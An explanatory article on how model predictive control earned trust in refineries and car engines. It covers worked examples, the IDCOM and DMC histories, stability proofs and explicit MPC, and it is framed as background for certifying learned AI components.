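# How model predictive control gained the trust of industry and regulators, and what that offers for certifying learned AI components

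## What model predictive control is and what it means to certify a controller

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer picks each command by solving an optimisation problem. The computer uses a mathematical model of the machine to predict the results of different sequences of commands, and searches for the sequence with the best predicted result that keeps the machine within its limits. It sends only the first command of that sequence, then takes a new measurement and repeats the process. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, trace the method to power plants and oil refineries in the 1970s. Engineers have since used it in production car engines, rocket landings and flight research.

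MPC is the usual choice for advanced control in refineries and chemical plants, but engineers have used it far less where a controller failure could kill people. In *Towards Dependable Embedded Model Predictive Control*, a survey whose newest references date from 2014, Johansen found little use of it in safety-critical products in the car, aerospace and medical industries. He attributed this to the difficulty of running and verifying an optimiser on a small, cheap computer.

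### Feedback and the PID controller

A controller reads a sensor and moves an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, to keep some quantity near a target. In feedback control, the command depends on the latest measurement, so the controller can correct for unforeseen disturbances. For a tank whose liquid should stay at a set level, the error is the target level minus the measured level. A crude controller opens the inlet fully whenever the level is low and shuts it whenever the level is high. The level swings back and forth because even a tiny error triggers the full response. Making the command proportional to the error reduces the swings, but often leaves the level slightly off target.

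The PID controller, the standard simple feedback controller, adds two terms to the proportional one:

u(t) = K · [ e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) · ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt ]

Here u is the command, e is the error, and K, Tᵢ and T_d are numbers that an engineer tunes. The integral sums the past error, so it keeps changing the command as long as any error persists, and the loop can settle only when the error is zero. The last term depends on how fast the error is changing, so the command takes some account of where the error is heading.

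This formula doesn't include limits. It may call for a valve to open further when it is already fully open, so engineers write extra code to stop the integral from growing while the valve is fully open. A single PID loop also doesn't account for its effect on neighbouring loops. In plants with many interacting quantities, engineers used to connect PID loops with selector switches and other blocks, and Qin and Badgwell remark that it is often hard to translate the plant's requirements into such a structure. MPC replaces that structure with one calculation, usually leaving the PID loops below in place and sending them their targets.

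### The MPC cycle

At each step the controller measures the state of the system (or estimates it, when no sensor measures it directly), predicts, optimises, applies the first command and repeats. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, give the general problem in a form close to this:

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V(x_N)

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with x₀ the measured state, and (xₖ, uₖ) within the permitted set at every step.

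The unknowns are the N future commands u₀ to u_N₋₁, where N is the horizon, the number of steps the controller predicts. The model f computes the next state from a state and a command. The function ℓ assigns a penalty to each predicted state and command, and V assigns a penalty to the final predicted state. Constraints, such as a maximum pressure or steering angle, define the permitted set.

If the model and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the task is a quadratic program (QP), the usual form in industry. The software that solves it is called the solver. If the quadratic cost never curves downwards, the QP is convex, and any solution that is the best among nearby alternatives is also the best overall. This matters for approval because, with a nonlinear model, a solver can return a solution that is the best among nearby alternatives but still poor, and typical solvers cannot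 detect this.

### A worked example

Let x be the liquid's height above its target, in centimetres, and let u be the change in height that a pump makes in one step. The model is x(next) = x + u. The pump can raise or lower the liquid by at most 1 centimetre per step, so the constraint is |u| ≤ 1. The horizon is one step, and the controller minimises (x + u)² + u², which penalises both the remaining deviation and the pumping effort.

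The cost expands to 2u² + 2xu + x², which is quadratic in u, so this is a QP with one unknown. The cost's slope is 2x + 4u, which is zero at u = −x/2. The answer is that value if it lies within the limits, and otherwise the limit nearest to it.

| Measured state x | −x/2 | Command u | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

From x = 3 the commands are −1, −1 and −0.5, and the next states are 2, 1 and 0.5. For this toy problem MPC does the same as a proportional controller with a clipped output. The optimiser becomes useful when there are several interacting variables, limits on the states, or a longer horizon.

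Rawlings and colleagues solve the same system with a horizon of two steps, which shows why the controller applies only the first command of each plan. At x = 2 the best plan is −1 followed by −0.5. The controller applies the −1 and reaches x = 1, as predicted. It then solves again, and the best first command is now −0.6 instead of the planned −0.5, because the horizon has moved forward and includes one more future step. In a real tank, the new measurement would also reveal any leak or inflow that the model had missed.

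Limits on the state can leave the solver with no solution. Suppose the level one step ahead must not exceed 1.5. From x = 3 the pump can lower the level only to 2, so no permitted command satisfies the constraint. Designers therefore turn such limits into soft constraints, which the controller may break at a penalty. The limit becomes x + u ≤ 1.5 + s, where s is never negative and is heavily penalised. The solver now returns u = −1 with s = 0.5, and the nonzero s also warns that the limit will probably be exceeded. Johansen recommends softening every constraint except perhaps the physical limits on the commands, and notes that this makes the optimisation larger.

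### Why an optimiser is harder to approve than a formula

A PID controller runs the same few lines of arithmetic at every step. An engineer can read them, work out their running time and test them at the extremes. MPC computes its command with an iterative algorithm, which improves a guess until it is good enough or time runs out.

In the tank example, the right command at x = 1 is −0.5. A simple solver starts from 0, moves the guess downhill by an eighth of the slope, clips it to the limits and repeats. Its first three guesses are −0.25, −0.375 and −0.4375, each with half the error of the one before. If the computer has time for only two passes, the pump receives −0.375. For this problem the error at least halves on every pass from any state, so ten passes always bring it below 0.001, and an assessor could accept ten passes as a bound on the solver's work. In larger problems the number of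 passes needed can vary a lot with the state, and a useful bound is much harder to obtain.

Controllers often have little time to compute a command. *Embedded Optimization Methods for Industrial Automatic Control*, by Ferreau, Almér and colleagues, reports that controllers in process plants solve an optimization problem every few seconds or minutes, while those in cars typically have 10 to 100 milliseconds and those in power electronics 20 to 1,000 microseconds. At the faster rates, no operator can check a command before it takes effect. The paper's definition of an embedded method (one fit to run inside a product) therefore requires a sufficiently accurate answer by a deadline fixed in advance. If designers cannot rule out that the algorithm will fail, Ferreau and colleagues want the system at least to detect the failure and fall back on something else.

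Johansen notes that a solver can miss the optimum for reasons other than speed, including programming errors, rounding errors and badly conditioned problems. He concludes that it is generally hard to judge from the solver's own output whether a command is correct and safe. Much of the optimisation software at the time was also proprietary, so users had to treat it more or less as a black box.

Even with a perfect solver, a small measurement error can sometimes make the controller's command jump. Rawlings and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for a linear model with linear constraints and a unique solution at each state, because the command then changes continuously with the state. For nonlinear models, they give an example with two state variables in which the best command switches between positive and negative without passing through zero, so two almost identical measurements can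 produce opposite commands. A test engineer who samples states on a grid could easily miss the place where this happens.

In principle, engineers can avoid the iteration by solving the problem beforehand for every state and storing the resulting control laws, such as the clipped −x/2 for the tank. This works for small problems, and car engineers have used it, but it is usually impractical with many state variables and constraints.

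### Verification, validation and three kinds of acceptance

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether a product built to that specification does what its users need where they will use it. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter on systems engineering, phrases these checks as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

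For the tank, a specification might require a command within 0.001 of the true optimum, in under 5 milliseconds, for any level within 10 centimetres of the target. Suppose the program passes every check against this specification, but the installed pump has only half the strength used in the model. Starting from x = 3, the level then goes to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 instead of 2, 1 and 0.5. Verification would not reveal the mismatch, because each command is still exactly optimal for the model. Only validation on the real tank would reveal it.

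Rawlings and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on where each prediction must end, an MPC controller that can solve its first optimization problem can solve every later one. The proof assumes that the next state is exactly what the model predicts. Disturbances or model error can break this guarantee, and restoring it takes extra design work.

Verification and validation produce evidence. Someone must then accept it, and people use the word "certified" loosely for three quite different acts.

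Legal approval comes from an authority with the power to forbid a product. NASA describes certification in this strict sense as an audit in which developers give a certifying authority evidence that the design is fit for flight or use. Aircraft need this kind of approval, but US federal safety standards do not require it for cars. NHTSA, the national road safety agency, does not approve or certify vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own, and the agency tests some of them for compliance. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* contrasts this with type approval, in which a government requires testing.

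Assessing a product against an industry standard means judging whether the product and its development record meet the standard's published requirements. Four standards matter most for controllers.

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, and IEC (2010) names as a major objective that committees should derive standards for particular sectors from it.
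- IEC 61511 covers the safety systems of the process industries, such as those that shut a plant down.
- ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and grades how strict the development must be.
- DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software, with objectives that depend on how severe a failure would be.

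These texts change slowly. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and voting on a third edition of its first part closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

A regulator can accept a standard as a way to comply with its regulations without requiring it. The US aviation authority, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance, but not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Its European counterpart, EASA, also allows an applicant to choose another means if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it (*AMC 20-115D*, 2017).

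A company can decide to deploy a controller without involving an authority or an assessor. A refinery that switches on an MPC system typically risks its own money and has PID loops underneath, often with an independent safety system that can shut the unit down. Johansen points out that this arrangement let companies run MPC on ordinary office-type computers, since other equipment already handled safety. Without such layers, the MPC system itself would have to be shown to be safe. Some machines also lack a safe state to fall back to, such as an aircraft that has lost its steering. The thousands of successful process installations that Ferreau and colleagues mention are therefore good evidence that companies found MPC worth deploying, but weak evidence that any authority would approve it as the only safeguard against a fatal fault.

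### Learned components

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual example is a neural network, which has numerical parameters, often millions of them, that a training algorithm adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. For the tank, one could train a small network on pairs of states and commands, such as state 3 with command −1 and state 1 with command −0.5, and then use it to control the pump.

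Such a network would be easier to approve than MPC in one respect. Once training ends, an ordinary network performs the same arithmetic for every input, so its running time is about as predictable as that of a PID controller. But it has no readable statement of its objective. An MPC designer writes down the model, the cost and the limits, and anyone can check an answer against them. For example, at x = 1 the slope 2x + 4u is zero at u = −0.5, so that command is optimal however the solver found it. The tank network's answers could be checked the same way, because its training examples came from an equation. No such equation exists for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, because nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

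MPC was also introduced as software whose commands no one could work out by reading the code. Over five decades, it gained considerable trust in some industries and little in others. Makers of learned components need to know which of the steps that earned this trust relied on a written model, cost function and set of limits, and which would work without them.

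## Refineries and chemical plants, 1973 to 2000

Control theorists had the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, a method for optimal control, more than a decade before the first MPC systems, but refineries and chemical plants hardly used it. LQG grew out of work that Rudolf Kalman published from 1960. It uses a linear model and a quadratic cost, as most MPC does, but its optimisation problem contains no limits. The command is therefore just a fixed set of gains multiplied by an estimate of the state. Even a slow computer could calculate that, and LQG caught on quickly in aerospace.

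Qin and Badgwell give several reasons why linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control failed in process plants. The most profitable operating point of a unit often lies where several limits meet, so LQG, which ignores limits, is little help there. The units are nonlinear, and their behaviour drifts as catalysts age. Each unit also differs from the next, which made it hard to justify the cost of deriving a model from physics and chemistry, though aircraft makers could afford such models. Qin and Badgwell suspect that workplace culture mattered most, because the technicians and engineers who ran plant controls either had never encountered LQG or thought it impractical.

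The idea of optimising again at every step was also in print by then. Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers* cites a 1968 paper by Rafal and Stevens, who controlled a distillation column this way but looked only one step ahead because their computer could do no more. Plants had used computers to choose economic operating points since about 1959, using steady-state models and recalculating every few hours. Nikolaou thinks the 1973 energy crisis was a major reason for going beyond this, because it forced refineries to run close to their limits. By then computers were also fast enough to repeat the calculation every few minutes.

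### IDCOM

Engineers at the French company Adersa built one of the first two MPC systems and named the software IDCOM, for identification and command. They presented it at a conference in 1976. *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (Richalet, Rault and colleagues, 1978) describes its use on a refinery column, a power station's steam generator and a PVC plant. The engineers had waited to disclose the principles until a significant number of complex applications had run continuously for more than a year.

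The method starts with an experiment on the running plant. Engineers add small test signals to the inputs and record how the outputs respond. Richalet and colleagues liked to add the signals to the set points (targets) of the existing PID controllers, which went on working during the test. This reduced the risk and made the operators more tolerant. From the records, the engineers fit an impulse response, a list of numbers giving the effect of a brief input pulse one step later, two steps later and so on. The predicted output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

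y(n) = h₁·u(n−1) + h₂·u(n−2) + … + h_N·u(n−N)

The refinery column needed 12 such lists with 30 numbers in each. The model contains no physics and uses more numbers than a compact set of equations would, but nobody has to guess the form of the equations first. Because each list is finite, the model suits only processes that settle by themselves after a disturbance.

At each step the program draws a reference trajectory, a smooth curve from the latest measurement to the target. In the simplest version, each step along the curve covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If the fraction is one half and the output is 8 degrees off, the curve passes through errors of 4, 2 and 1 degrees. The program adjusts the future inputs until the predicted output lies close to the curve, checks them against limits on their size and rate of change, and applies the first input. The main tuning parameter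 is how long the curve takes to reach the target, and with a slower curve the controller tolerates more model error.

The same iterative algorithm fitted the model and computed the control inputs. The weights h and the inputs u play symmetrical roles in the weighted sum, so a procedure that finds h from known inputs and outputs can also find u from a known h and a desired output. For four inputs and two outputs, the program and its data took up about 4 kilobytes.

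Richalet and colleagues proposed overhauling the controller's model perhaps once a year, with a person inspecting the result before it went into the control program. They decided against letting the controller relearn its model continuously because a faulty instrument can corrupt the data in ways that a person spots easily but an algorithm may miss. The steam generator was an exception, because its behaviour changed with the load and the computer had to keep updating the model's gains.

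### Dynamic matrix control

Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, developed a similar method independently. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reprints his thesis proposal of August 1969 and a 2010 letter in which he recalled the first test. During a strike in 1973, salaried staff took over Shell's New Orleans refinery, and Cutler spent three or four months locked in there. He wrote the program and tried it on the plant. Because he was the process manager of the catalytic cracking department, he wrote, "I did not have to ask anyone for permission". Shell adopted the method, and in January 1976 one of its managers wrote that the company could no longer patent it because it had been in commercial use for more than a year. Shell applied for a patent anyway in October 1979, naming Prett, Ramaker and Cutler as the inventors (*Dynamic Matrix Control Method*). Cutler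 and Ramaker presented the algorithm publicly in 1979 and 1980.

Dynamic matrix control (DMC) begins with a step test. An engineer raises one input, holds it there, and records each output until it settles. For example, if opening a furnace's fuel valve by one unit raises the outlet temperature by 1 degree after one minute and by a total of 2 degrees from the second minute on, the step response is 1, 2, 2. These numbers are the running sums of the impulse response 1, 1, 0, so step-response and impulse-response models contain the same information.

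DMC assumes that the effects of separate moves add up. If a is the valve move now and b is the move one minute later, the predicted rises are:

- after one minute, a
- after two minutes, 2a + b
- after three minutes, 2a + 2b

The coefficients in these lines form the dynamic matrix. Every line should equal 4, but two moves cannot in general satisfy three equations. The controller therefore takes the least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared misses:

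(4 − a)² + (4 − 2a − b)² + (4 − 2a − 2b)²

The minimum lies at a = 3.11 and b = −1.33. The controller would open the valve sharply, overshoot the target by 0.89 degrees and then partly close the valve. To prevent this, DMC penalizes the moves, a technique known as move suppression. Adding a² + b² to the sum gives a = 2 and b = 0, and the predicted temperature reaches the target after two minutes and stays there.

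Move suppression also makes the controller less sensitive to errors in the model. If the real furnace responds 50% more strongly than it did in the test, the first plan has raised the temperature by 4.67 degrees after one minute, already past the target, while the second has raised it by 3 degrees.

The controller uses feedback to correct its predictions. If the thermometer shows a rise of 1.5 degrees after the first minute, where the model predicted 2, the controller lowers all its later predictions by 0.5 degrees, and its next move becomes 0.25 instead of 0. This correction assumes that every discrepancy comes from a constant disturbance. Qin and Badgwell criticise this assumption as a cause of slow recovery.

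The first version of DMC did not need an iterative solver. The least-squares solution depends on the step response in a fixed way, so engineers could do the hard part of the calculation beforehand. For the furnace with move suppression, the first move is always a quarter of the predicted error after one minute plus a quarter of the predicted error after two minutes. An engineer could check this formula by hand, much as they could check a PID controller.

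### Constraints and QDMC

The simple formula no longer works once the controller must respect limits. Prett and Gillette reported in 1980 that they had modified DMC for catalytic crackers, the refinery units that break heavy oil into lighter products. When a future input came close to its limit, their program added an equation that pushed it back, which meant that part of the matrix calculation had to run online. In 1983, Shell's engineers presented a more systematic method called QDMC. They wrote all the limits on inputs and outputs into the problem as inequalities, which turned it into a quadratic program.

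Suppose the furnace's target temperature is also the highest allowed, and the controller uses no move suppression. The least-squares plan would exceed the limit in the second minute. The QP solution opens the valve less in the first minute, so the temperature reaches the limit without exceeding it.

| Problem | Move now (a) | Next move (b) | Predicted rise after 1, 2 and 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
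| Least squares | 3.11 | −1.33 | 3.11, 4.89, 3.56 |
| Least squares with move suppression | 2 | 0 | 2, 4, 4 |
| QP with an upper limit of 4 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 2.4, 4, 3.2 |

A clipped formula, like the one for the tank in the previous section, can keep the valve within its range but cannot reduce the current move to avoid exceeding a temperature limit two minutes later. Qin and Badgwell describe how García and Morshedi demonstrated QDMC on a furnace with three burners and three controlled temperatures, and reported good results at Shell on problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs. QDMC's quadratic program was convex, so standard commercial software could solve it.

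In larger applications, a disturbance could leave the QP without a solution, and softening every limit could make the controller slightly violate important limits to respect trivial ones. Vendors responded in the late 1980s with products that ranked the limits and dropped the least important first. Sensors also failed during operation. In a simulated cracker controlled by one of these products, IDCOM-M, the loss of an oxygen analyser left the controller with two temperatures that responded to the inputs in almost the same way. IDCOM-M's supervisor program detected this and stopped controlling the less important temperature. With the supervisor switched off, the controller tried to control both and made erratic moves.

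Some vendors later stopped solving the optimization problem exactly. DMC-plus, the successor to DMC, sets any input that would exceed its limit to that limit, then solves the least-squares problem again for the other inputs. Qin and Badgwell note that the result is generally not optimal and that the loss in performance is hard to predict, though typically acceptable. In a refinery, such a loss mostly means less profit.

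### Where the money came from

Richalet and colleagues thought that steadier control usually earned almost nothing by itself, and that the profit came from moving the target closer to a limit. Suppose a column temperature must stay below 200 degrees for 95% of the time, and that it varies around its target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The target then has to be 8.2 degrees below the limit. On the refinery column, IDCOM cut the variance of two temperatures to a quarter of its former value, which halves the standard deviation. The same reduction in the example would let the target move to 4.1 degrees below the limit with no more violations than before.

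The refinery used the extra room to make more of its most valuable light product, for an estimated $150,000 a year. Two columns in the PVC plant together saved about $220,000. On the larger column, steam use fell by 1.5 tonnes an hour, or about 15%, for a claimed saving of $120,000 a year, which works out at $10 per tonne of steam over 8,000 hours. These are the developers' estimates for applications they chose to present, but a plant could check such figures against its own steam meters and sales.

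The PVC plant's staff watched the controller for a few months, then gradually lowered the column's minimum flow from 45 to 32 tonnes an hour over about a year. They could have stopped or gone back at any point. The operators' confidence grew in the same period, and Richalet and colleagues write that the operators would never have accepted a return to the old controls.

### The layers around the controller

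Qin and Badgwell describe a typical plant as a stack of control layers, each of which sends targets to the one below.

| Layer | Task | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimiser | Finds the most profitable steady operation for the whole plant | A day |
| Unit optimiser | Does the same for one unit in more detail | An hour |
| MPC | Moves the unit towards those targets within its limits | A minute |
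| PID loops | Hold each flow, pressure, temperature and level at its set point | A second |

Early installations differed in whether the computer replaced the plant's existing controllers. In what Richalet and colleagues call transparent control, IDCOM sent set points to conventional analog controllers, which could take over if the computer failed. Four columns and three furnaces in the PVC plant ran this way. On the refinery column, the computer replaced the main temperature controllers, although in such cases its commands often still went to small PID loops at the valves. Richalet and colleagues preferred transparent control because it had an analog back-up and a plant could introduce it gradually. Later products let engineers set hard limits on the size and speed of every MPC move, which kept the PID loops within their working range.

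A PID back-up keeps the unit running when the MPC computer stops, but it may not prevent an explosion if the pressure rises out of control. Many plants rely on an independent shutdown system for that, which opens or closes its own valves when a measurement passes a fixed trip point, whatever the MPC system has commanded. IEC 61511, the standard for these systems, first appeared in 2003, so early users of MPC could not have relied on the standard. But a plant that had a shutdown system could base its safety argument on that system and make no safety claims about MPC.

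MPC and the shutdown system are not completely separate. MPC moves a unit closer to its limits, and a badly tuned controller could cause more shutdowns. But as long as the shutdown system works, the company loses production in each shutdown and nobody is injured.

### How widely plants used it

Qin and Badgwell surveyed eight vendors of model predictive control in 1999 and counted more than 4,600 applications. Slides by Badgwell and Qin (2002), *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, put the figure for late 1995 at 2,200. The largest application, at a plant making olefins (the raw materials of many plastics), had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Its vendor, Aspen Technology, preferred to use one large controller where possible, while competitors split such problems into parts.

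Refining made up 67% of the linear applications that the vendors classified (1,985 of 2,941), and refining and petrochemicals together made up 86%. The slides give 67% for the two together, which doesn't match the vendors' numbers. Aerospace and defence accounted for 13 applications and cars for 7. Another 1,601 linear applications were unclassified.

The totals may be too high or too low. Each vendor decided what to count as one application, so a controller for an entire chemical plant counted as one, and an engine controller sold in thousands of copies could also count as one. The survey left out systems that companies such as Eastman Chemical developed for themselves and installations by licensees such as ExxonMobil. Qin and Badgwell invited only vendors with documented successes and did not set out to count failures or accidents, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from the survey.

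Skogestad and Adams write that most of the world's larger refineries still make extensive use of DMC in its original formulation. Computing time is no longer a concern at this pace. Cutler said in 2010 that his company's new controller for a Saudi ammonia plant adjusted 41 inputs every 10 seconds and took less than half a second to compute each adjustment.

Most of these controllers ran on models that engineers had fitted to test data, and a few already contained neural networks. Of the 93 nonlinear applications in the survey, 49 came from the two vendors whose products used neural networks. These networks can be unreliable outside the range of their training data, and both vendors guarded against this. Aspen Target calculated a confidence index while it ran and, when the index was poor, gradually switched off the network and relied on the linear part of its model. Process Perfecter bounded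 how strongly the network's output could respond to each input. Qin and Badgwell still found that the industry lacked methods to show whether a fitted model was good enough for control, or whether it had seriously deteriorated since the controller went into service.

### Stability theory arrived later

Nikolaou points out that plants had used MPC successfully for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for MPC with constraints. Such a proof shows that a control loop's swings cannot keep growing after a disturbance.

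Ordinary tests could miss this danger. Nikolaou retells an example by Zafiriou in which the model leaves out a short delay in the process. Without a limit on the output, the controller is stable for disturbances of any size. A designer might well add a limit of ±1 on the predicted output for safety. With that limit, the loop recovers from a step disturbance of 1.70, but one of 1.75 sets off oscillations that grow without bound. An engineer who tested only up to 1.70 would have found nothing wrong.

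The usual proof needs a condition on the end of each plan. The simplest is a terminal constraint, which requires the last predicted state to be exactly on target. Keerthi and Gilbert (1988) were among several researchers who proposed it. In the tank example from the previous section, the level starts 3 centimetres too high, the pump can change it by at most 1 centimetre per step, and the cost of each step is x² + u². A three-step plan that must end on target has to lower the level by 1 centimetre at every step, so its total cost is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17.

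After the first step the level is 2 centimetres too high. The controller could reuse the rest of the old plan and add a zero at the end, giving −1, −1, 0. This plan has a penalty of 7, which is the old 17 minus the 10 from the first step. The best new plan cannot have a higher penalty than that, and its penalty is 6.67. One step later the best plan has a penalty of 1.63. The best plan's penalty always falls by at least the penalty for the step just taken, and it can never go below zero. The penalties for individual steps must therefore shrink towards zero, so the level approaches its target.

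Requiring the plan to end exactly on target can be too strict when the pump is weak or the horizon is short. The alternative is a terminal cost, the term V(x_N) in the general MPC problem. Rawlings and Muske showed in 1993 how to choose this term for linear models so that it equals the cost of everything after the plan ends. The controller then behaves as if it planned for ever. In 2000, Mayne and three colleagues published a long review of results of this kind.

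These basic proofs assume a perfect model, no outside disturbances, a measured state and a solver that returns the true optimum. No real plant meets all four conditions. Researchers have extended the proofs to imperfect models and bounded disturbances, but Nikolaou warns that the resulting designs can be very cautious.

Qin and Badgwell report that practitioners did not see stability as a serious problem, even without a proof, and asked instead which variables to control, when to stop a plant test or how to find the cause of poor performance. None of the commercial products in their survey made full use of the new theory. For processes that settle by themselves, engineers got much of the same effect by predicting far ahead while planning only a few moves. DMC-plus also switched itself off if a plan ended too far from its steady-state target.

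Companies relied on a long commissioning procedure. Engineers stepped each input 8 to 15 times in a plant test that ran day and night for 5 to 15 days. They fitted the model, simulated the controller, and repeated the simulation with deliberately wrong models. Then they connected the controller to the real plant without letting it act, and compared its predictions with what happened. They let it take over only after these checks, and then adjusted the tuning.

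Qin and Badgwell warn that no simulation can cover every combination of active constraints. Twenty limits, each either active or not, give more than a million combinations. Plants could accept incomplete testing because most of their units were slow and settled on their own. If a controller began to oscillate, an operator usually had time to notice, switch it off and let the PID loops run the unit.

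## From prototype cars to production engines, 1995 to 2026

A driver cannot supervise an MPC system as refinery operators did, because a controller in a car typically sends a new command every few milliseconds. According to *The Development of Model Predictive Control in Automotive Industry* (Hrovat, Di Cairano and colleagues, 2012), Ford began exploring MPC in the early 1990s, mostly in simulation. In a 1996 study of a 2.9-litre engine at idle, giving the controller half a second's warning of a new load, such as the air conditioning, reduced the dip in engine speed by up to a factor of ten. Car computers at the time were too slow to run such a controller.

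### Less time, less memory and many more copies

Engineers tune a refinery's MPC system for one plant, experts supervise it, and the plant is so expensive that the price of the control computer hardly matters. Mass-produced products differ in all three respects, as Di Cairano (2012) points out in *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications*. One controller design has to cope with small differences between engines of the same type without being retuned for each car, run without supervision, and cost little. Slides by ABB (2016) add software requirements for MPC inside products, such as self-contained code and, typically, a fixed amount of memory.

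The engine control unit (ECU), the small computer that runs the engine software, must also work at temperatures from −40 to +50 °C, and at even higher temperatures near the engine. This limits the speed of its processor and memory. *Automotive Applications of Model Predictive Control* (Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2019) compares typical hardware as of 2017, when the survey was drafted.

| | Desktop processor | Automotive microcontroller |
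|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Thousands of MHz | Hundreds of MHz |
| Instructions per second | Hundreds of billions | Billions |
| Working memory | Tens of gigabytes | Thousands of kilobytes |
| Permanent storage | Thousands of gigabytes | Tens of megabytes |

The desktop machine is about a hundred times faster than the microcontroller and has about ten thousand times as much working memory. MPC also has to share the microcontroller, because a powerful one usually runs more than ten feedback loops and probably even more monitoring functions. The hardware was even weaker a decade earlier, when Stewart and Borrelli told designers in *A Model Predictive Control Framework for Industrial Turbodiesel Engine Control* (2008) to expect a processor below 60 MHz and less than 3 megabytes of flash memory.

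Carmakers often look to advanced control to save money on sensors and actuators, so a controller that needs a better computer loses much of its appeal. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky therefore advise developers to fit the controller into the existing ECU. They also warn against timing an MPC controller on a desktop computer and scaling the result, a common practice in research papers. They get better estimates by counting the worst-case number of operations or by running the code on the actual chip.

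### Solving the problem in advance

In 2002 Alberto Bemporad, Manfred Morari and two colleagues published explicit MPC, a method that removes the optimisation from the car. For a linear model with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, they showed that the possible states divide into regions, each with a fixed linear formula for the best command. A desktop computer can work out all the regions and formulas beforehand, so the ECU only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply its formula.

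In the tank example, where x is the liquid's height above its target, the best command u was −x/2, clipped to the pump's limits of −1 and 1. As a table, this becomes three laws:

- If x is between −2 and 2, u = −x/2.
- If x is above 2, u = −1.
- If x is below −2, u = +1.

These laws are the entire controller. Neighbouring laws give the same command where their regions meet (at x = 2 both give −1), so the command never jumps. With more state variables, the regions become flat-sided shapes in many dimensions, and the program tests a list of linear inequalities to find which one contains the current state.

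Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky explain why a table of control laws suited the engineers who write ECU software. Those engineers were used to PID controllers, and a table was a much smaller change than an online solver. Using the table takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, and engineers can easily count the operations in the worst case. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky thought MPC had a chance of reaching production only if developers started with something this simple and moved to more advanced versions as confidence grew.

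The table also makes testing easier. MPC always returns the same command for a given state, so engineers can test it with a list of individual states, as Di Cairano notes. An adaptive controller changes as it runs, so it needs whole histories as test inputs. This advantage applies only to the table. Most engine controllers also need a program that estimates the state from noisy sensors, whose output also depends on earlier readings.

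### Why tables grow too large

Each region corresponds to one set of constraints that the best plan meets exactly. In the tank there are three such sets: neither limit, the lower limit or the upper limit. For a problem with n_c constraints and n_v unknowns, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky give an upper bound on the number of these sets:

C(n_c, 0) + C(n_c, 1) + … + C(n_c, m), where m is the smaller of n_c and n_v

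Here C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h items from n. The tank has two constraints and one unknown, so the bound is 1 + 2 = 3. A controller that plans three moves of one valve, each with an upper and a lower limit, has six constraints and three unknowns, so its bound is 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 = 42. Ten moves give 20 constraints and ten unknowns, and the bound is 616,666.

The true number is usually smaller, because the bound includes impossible cases such as a valve at both of its limits at once. If each move can only be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, the number of combinations still grows exponentially, from 3³ = 27 for three moves to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten.

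Engineers also cannot easily adjust the controller after deployment or update its model as conditions change, because the algorithm that builds the tables is too complex to run in the vehicle. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky nevertheless wrote in 2017 that explicit MPC had arguably been the main way to put MPC into cars until then. Researchers are still working on it, for example in *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025).

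### Ford's prototypes

Idle speed control was a good first test. An idling engine must turn fast enough not to stall, but a higher speed burns more fuel. The controller can open the throttle, which raises the torque after a delay of about 0.12 seconds. It can also advance the spark, which raises the torque within about 0.03 seconds, but only if the engine normally runs with the spark later than its most efficient setting. This margin, called the spark reserve, wastes fuel. A controller that handles sudden loads better can run the engine at a lower idle speed and with a smaller reserve.

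In *An MPC design flow for automotive control and applications to idle speed regulation* (2008), Di Cairano, Yanakiev and colleagues designed an explicit controller for idle speed to avoid running optimisation software in the ECUs of commercial vehicles. The target speed was 650 revolutions per minute (rpm), with soft constraints at 450 and 2,000. Every 30 milliseconds the controller predicted 0.9 seconds ahead and planned two moves of each input. Its table of control laws had 131 regions and occupied about 100 kilobytes. Finding and applying the right law took fewer than 45,000 operations in the worst case, or 1.5 million per second. The engineers estimated this at 1.5 to 5% of a conventional ECU's computing power, which is available at idle because many engine tasks then run less often.

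At this size, each region takes about 0.76 kilobytes. A table with 59,049 regions would take about 45 megabytes, 15 times the flash memory that Stewart and Borrelli reported for ECUs of the same year.

The explicit form also let the engineers check stability. Near the target, the controller follows a single linear law. They calculated that under this law the slowest-fading deviation shrinks to 97.26% of its size at each step, so it halves about every 0.75 seconds. This result holds only near the target and only for the model. A guarantee for all states would have required a longer prediction horizon and therefore a larger table.

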